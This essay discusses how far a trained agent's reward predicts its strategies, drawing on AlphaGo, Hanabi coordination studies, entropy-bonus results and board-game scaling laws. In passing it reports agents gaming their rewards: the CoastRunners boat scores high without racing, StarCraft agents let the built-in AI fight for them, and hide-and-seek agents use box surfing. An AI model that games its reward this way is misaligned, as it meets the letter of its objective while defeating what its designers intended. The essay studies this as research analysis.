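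Knowing a trained agent's reward can help someone predict the result it will reach, but not necessarily the moves it will choose. Someone who knew AlphaGo's reward and trusted its strength could have predicted that it would win the second game in Seoul and still have given move 37 almost no chance of being played.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference website about AI, traces the idea to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot give a character cleverer plans than the author can think of. Similarly, anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making that move.

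However, unpredictability alone is not a sign of skill. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is just as hard to predict. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The spectator's predictions of the next move are then the same for both programs, but he should expect Deep Blue to win far more often. A move he rated at 1% is probably better than he realized if Deep Blue plays it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

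The commentators who took move 37 for a mistake were treating AlphaGo a little like RandomBlue, a player that picks its moves at random. They were wrong, but their doubt was reasonable, because a surprising move is a good sign only if the player is reliably strong in that kind of position. Kasparov credited Deep Blue with deep insight for a move that may have come from a bug, and AlphaGo's 79th move in the fourth game against Lee really was a mistake.

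Some readers doubted that predicting an outcome without the steps was remarkable. One noted that a pinball bounces unpredictably but always ends up in the hole at the bottom, and another, in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, that many tosses of a fair coin will come up heads about half the time. But in both examples, you can work out the outcome from the probabilities of the individual steps, which is not true of Deep Blue. A third reader gave a better example, a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can predict when it will switch the heating on. The pattern therefore requires only a system that adjusts its actions to reach a goal, and such a system need not be intelligent.

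The larger difficulty with trained agents is that training can fail, and even when it works, the reward predicts only the outcome it measures. The Nim agents never learned winning play on large boards, and the boat in CoastRunners earned a high score without racing the way its designers expected.

### One reward, two stable habits

Suppose two players each choose A or B without talking. They receive the following rewards, the same for both players.

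| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 2 | 0 |
| Player chooses B | 0 | 1 |

If the partner chooses A with probability *p*, choosing A earns 2*p* on average and choosing B earns 1 − *p*. A is better only when *p* is above one third, so a reader can't predict from this table alone that trained agents will choose A.

If both players start with a 40% chance of choosing A, then A earns 0.8 on average and B earns 0.6, so both choose A more often and its advantage grows. If they start at 30%, A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.7, so both shift towards B, which makes A even less rewarding. Once both choose B, neither can improve alone, because a player who switches to A gets 0 instead of 1. If both players start with the same chance of choosing A, and every starting chance is equally likely, a third of training runs end at B.

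Agents trained on the same reward can develop different habits. For example, separate AlphaZero runs preferred different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. These differences are much larger in games where players have to understand each other.

### Hanabi partners who cannot understand each other

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards of each colour in order. The highest possible score is 25, and playing three cards out of order ends the game. Because hints are scarce, partners do better if they agree on extra meanings for them.

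In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with each of four methods. They compared each agent's score when paired with its training partner to its score when paired with agents from other runs of the same method.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
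| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the extra task, the agent had to predict which cards it could safely play or discard. All four methods produced excellent teams, so the differences in the last column can't be inferred from the scores in the middle one. One standard agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took it to mean "play your second card". Anyone who knew the reward and the method could have predicted a score of about 24, but not what that hint would mean.

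The standard agents' score of 2.52 probably overstates how much chance alone matters, because the 12 agents had four different network designs as well as different random starting points. Hu and colleagues also tested an agent from earlier work with others that differed only in their random starting points, and it averaged 20.99.

Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method makes arbitrary agreements useless during training. They illustrate it with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they match. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Partners who train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. With a stranger who has independently settled on one of the nine, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Strangers can single out only the tenth lever, so choosing it reliably earns them 0.9.

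In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player in every training game. Agents then can't rely on a special meaning for red hints, because the partner may see red as blue. They can still use a meaning that is the same for every colour, and one Other-Play agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

The problem is probably smaller in games like Go and chess than in Hanabi. In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a perfect strategy is safe against every opponent and does not have to match anyone's habits. Two chess networks that tend to play different replies to the Ruy Lopez can still play well against each other. Dota 2 teammates are more like Hanabi partners, although copies of one network controlled all five OpenAI Five heroes, so they always shared the same habits.

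### When stronger exploration removes the difference

Perhaps the variety comes from a poor choice of training settings rather than the reward. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence for this. Many training methods include an entropy bonus, which encourages an agent to spread its probabilities over several actions. Forkel and colleagues trained ordinary Hanabi agents with different strengths of this bonus, then had each agent always play its top-rated action.

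| Players | Strength of bonus | Score with training partners | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

The stronger bonus almost eliminated the misunderstandings and barely lowered the scores with training partners. The game with A and B shows why it can help. A strong enough bonus pulls both players towards even odds, wherever they started. At even odds, choosing A earns 1 on average and choosing B earns 0.5, so both players end up favouring A. Forkel and colleagues proved more generally that in cooperative games, with a strong enough bonus, an idealized form of training reaches the same policy from every starting point.

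The bonus can also prevent agents from learning the best strategy. In another of the paper's examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, show Bob the animal at a penalty of 3, or end the game for a reward of 1. The light works only if both agree on what it means. Showing the animal earns 7 with any sensible partner, and agents trained with the right bonus learn to do it.

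If showing the animal takes 8 off the reward, it can still earn 2, which is better than ending the game. But if Bob always guesses, he has to be right more than 95% of the time for showing the animal to be worthwhile, compared with 70% with the smaller deduction. A bonus strong enough to prevent arbitrary signals makes Bob too erratic to be right that often, so Alice learns to end the game. Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in the cooperative game Yokai, where agents from separate runs became compatible only when the bonus was so strong that they could hardly learn to play.

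Earlier researchers had made agents more compatible with unfamiliar partners, but those agents scored lower with their training partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes three-player Hanabi agents that used no special meanings. They scored 20.52 with their training partners and 20.41 with agents from other runs, compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for Other-Play. Forkel and colleagues' agents later scored above 24 on both measures, so agents did not have to give up points to be compatible in this game.

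These results weaken the claim that a reward does not determine behaviour, because the right training method can make separate runs agree. But the reward was the same in every row of the table, and an exploration setting determined whether agents from separate runs could play together. An observer would also still have to train or study an agent to learn what its hints mean.

Some details of the training matter less. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of the training program, which differed in details such as the number of network layers. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their training partners. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 when playing with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from different versions. These details made no measurable difference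 to how well competent agents played together, though they may have affected which agents became competent.

### Data, opponents and rules

The earlier cases show these influences. KataGo and its adversary learned very different ways to win at Go because they practised against different opponents. AlphaStar depended on human games, and OpenAI Five's early style of constant attack depended on the courier rule.

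Agents may also be easier to combine if they started from similar data. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test in which the language model Grok 3 Mini joined Hanabi teams of another model, o4-mini. With copies of themselves, the two models averaged 14.9 and 11.3 points, and the mixed teams scored in between. The paper calls this preliminary evidence. One possible reason is that both models had learned from human writing and so interpreted hints in similar ways, whereas agents trained by self-play have to invent their own meanings.

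Go is the best argument that these influences matter less than they seem to. AlphaGo Zero and other self-taught programs rediscovered many of the openings and corner sequences that people already used, and KataGo chose the same shoulder hit as move 37. If such different starting points lead to similar play, the rules of Go and the reward for winning must together determine much of how the programs play.

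The agreement is impressive, but the programs did not reach it fully independently. They all learned through self-play with tree search and broadly similar networks, and KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share a weakness involving ring-shaped groups of stones. Some of their common opening preferences could also come from the shared method. Programs should also agree most in the opening, because they practise its first positions in every game.

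Developers know the data, opponents and rules as well as the reward, so they don't have to predict strategies from the reward alone. Using that knowledge would have improved several predictions. But the combined effect of these factors is hard to work out, and the most dependable way to do so is to run the training, if possible on a smaller scale first.

### What small experiments can forecast

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength grew with computing power in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Between random and perfect play, the best agents gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Each extra row and column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven. Results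 from the small boards accurately predicted the strength of agents on the larger ones, and Jones found no sudden jumps that might have marked the discovery of a key idea.

An agent with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the time. Jones points out that a lottery gives the same figure. If one player draws one random number and the other draws two, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two numbers wins two thirds of the time. Training might similarly give an agent more chances to find a good strategy. Jones says the match could be a coincidence, but the lottery shows how someone can predict a win rate precisely without knowing anything about the winning strategy.

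Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, a game about making lines of five on a board with rotating quarters. For agents trained for long enough, and not yet close to perfect play, the expected score in Connect Four was

expected score = 1 / (1 + (opponent's network size / own network size)^0.88)

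If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, an agent with a network twice as large as its opponent's would score about 65%. In Pentago, the exponent for network size was 0.87. The exponent for computing power was 0.55 in both games, so an agent with twice as much computing power would score about 59%. That is lower than in Hex, and Neumann and Gros do not know why, so a forecaster cannot assume that the figure from one game applies to another.

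This pattern does not hold in every game. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that agents for checkers and the African board game Oware grew stronger with size up to a point and then abruptly weaker. Connect Four games keep branching into more positions, but checkers and Oware games tend to end in a fairly small set of positions, which therefore come up very often in training. The largest Oware agents became better at judging these late positions and worse at judging the more important early ones. Someone might have predicted this from the structure of the game, but not from the reward for winning, which was the same as in Connect Four.

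The same paper reports that in Connect Four, agents' estimates of who was winning were most accurate for common positions and became steadily worse for rarer ones, even though the rarer positions were easier for a conventional program to solve. KataGo's trouble with rings fits this pattern, since rings almost never arose in its self-play. A developer could have used the pattern to predict that KataGo would be weak in unusual positions, but not that rings would be one of its weaknesses.

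These forecasts are mainly about strength. A researcher who knows how often a Hex agent will win on a large board still doesn't know where it will place its first stone. Even strength was hard to judge in 2016, when Lee expected to beat AlphaGo easily.

### Explanations after the event

Many of the surprises, such as OpenAI Five's early buybacks, seem less mysterious after a careful reading of the reward. These explanations are useful but much easier to find once the behaviour is known, and the same reward table could have supported the opposite prediction. To test whether the reward helps predict strategies, someone would have to write down forecasts before training and count the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

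The hide-and-seek researchers came close to predicting their agents' strategies. Four of the six main strategies did not surprise them, although people remember the experiment largely for box surfing.

The best-known cases in other games are also a selected sample. If experts find five of a program's 500 moves in a match astonishing, people may discuss those five for years and forget the rest. Someone who always predicted that AlphaGo Zero's network would choose the professional's move would have been right about half the time, even though Go often offers hundreds of legal moves.

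Good scores can also hide unexpected strategies. Researchers had to watch their StarCraft II agents play to discover that the agents were letting the built-in AI fight for them, and nobody knows how many similar tricks went unnoticed.

Scores in Hanabi indirectly measure how well people can predict an agent, because a player has to anticipate what a partner will do with a hint. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, although both agents scored about 24 with their own training partners. The study was small and the players were not experts, but it suggests that how well people can anticipate an agent depends heavily on how the agent was trained, and that a strong agent need not be hard to predict.

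### What experts missed and what nobody could have known

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a system smarter than any human will do, even if they know its goals. His proof is that a person who could predict all the system's decisions could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict better than chance.

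The proof works only for unaided people. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand to find its exact moves. That would be too slow to be practical, but a developer can do it quickly with a second copy of the program, much as KataGo's adversary used KataGo's own policy.

Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. The adversary is a counterexample, since a novice could beat it even though its strategy was new to the whole Go world. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, allows that an AI may surprise people by searching possibilities they find hard to explore, even if it is less capable than they are overall.

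Whether someone could have predicted move 37 depends on what they knew and what they could run. No expert is known to have predicted it, and no one could have deduced it from the reward for winning alone. But AlphaGo's developers could have set up the position on a second copy of the program and would probably have seen the move, though randomness in the search could have led to a different one. Predicting it before AlphaGo was trained would have been far harder, because another training run might have produced a program that favored different moves.

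Someone could have predicted the boat race strategy from a map of the course and some arithmetic, without training an agent. They could also have found box surfing in the simulator before any training, by putting an agent on top of a box and having it pull. KataGo's weakness against rings was harder to find. A few test games would have revealed it to anyone who suspected it, but people learned what to test only from a program trained specifically to beat KataGo.
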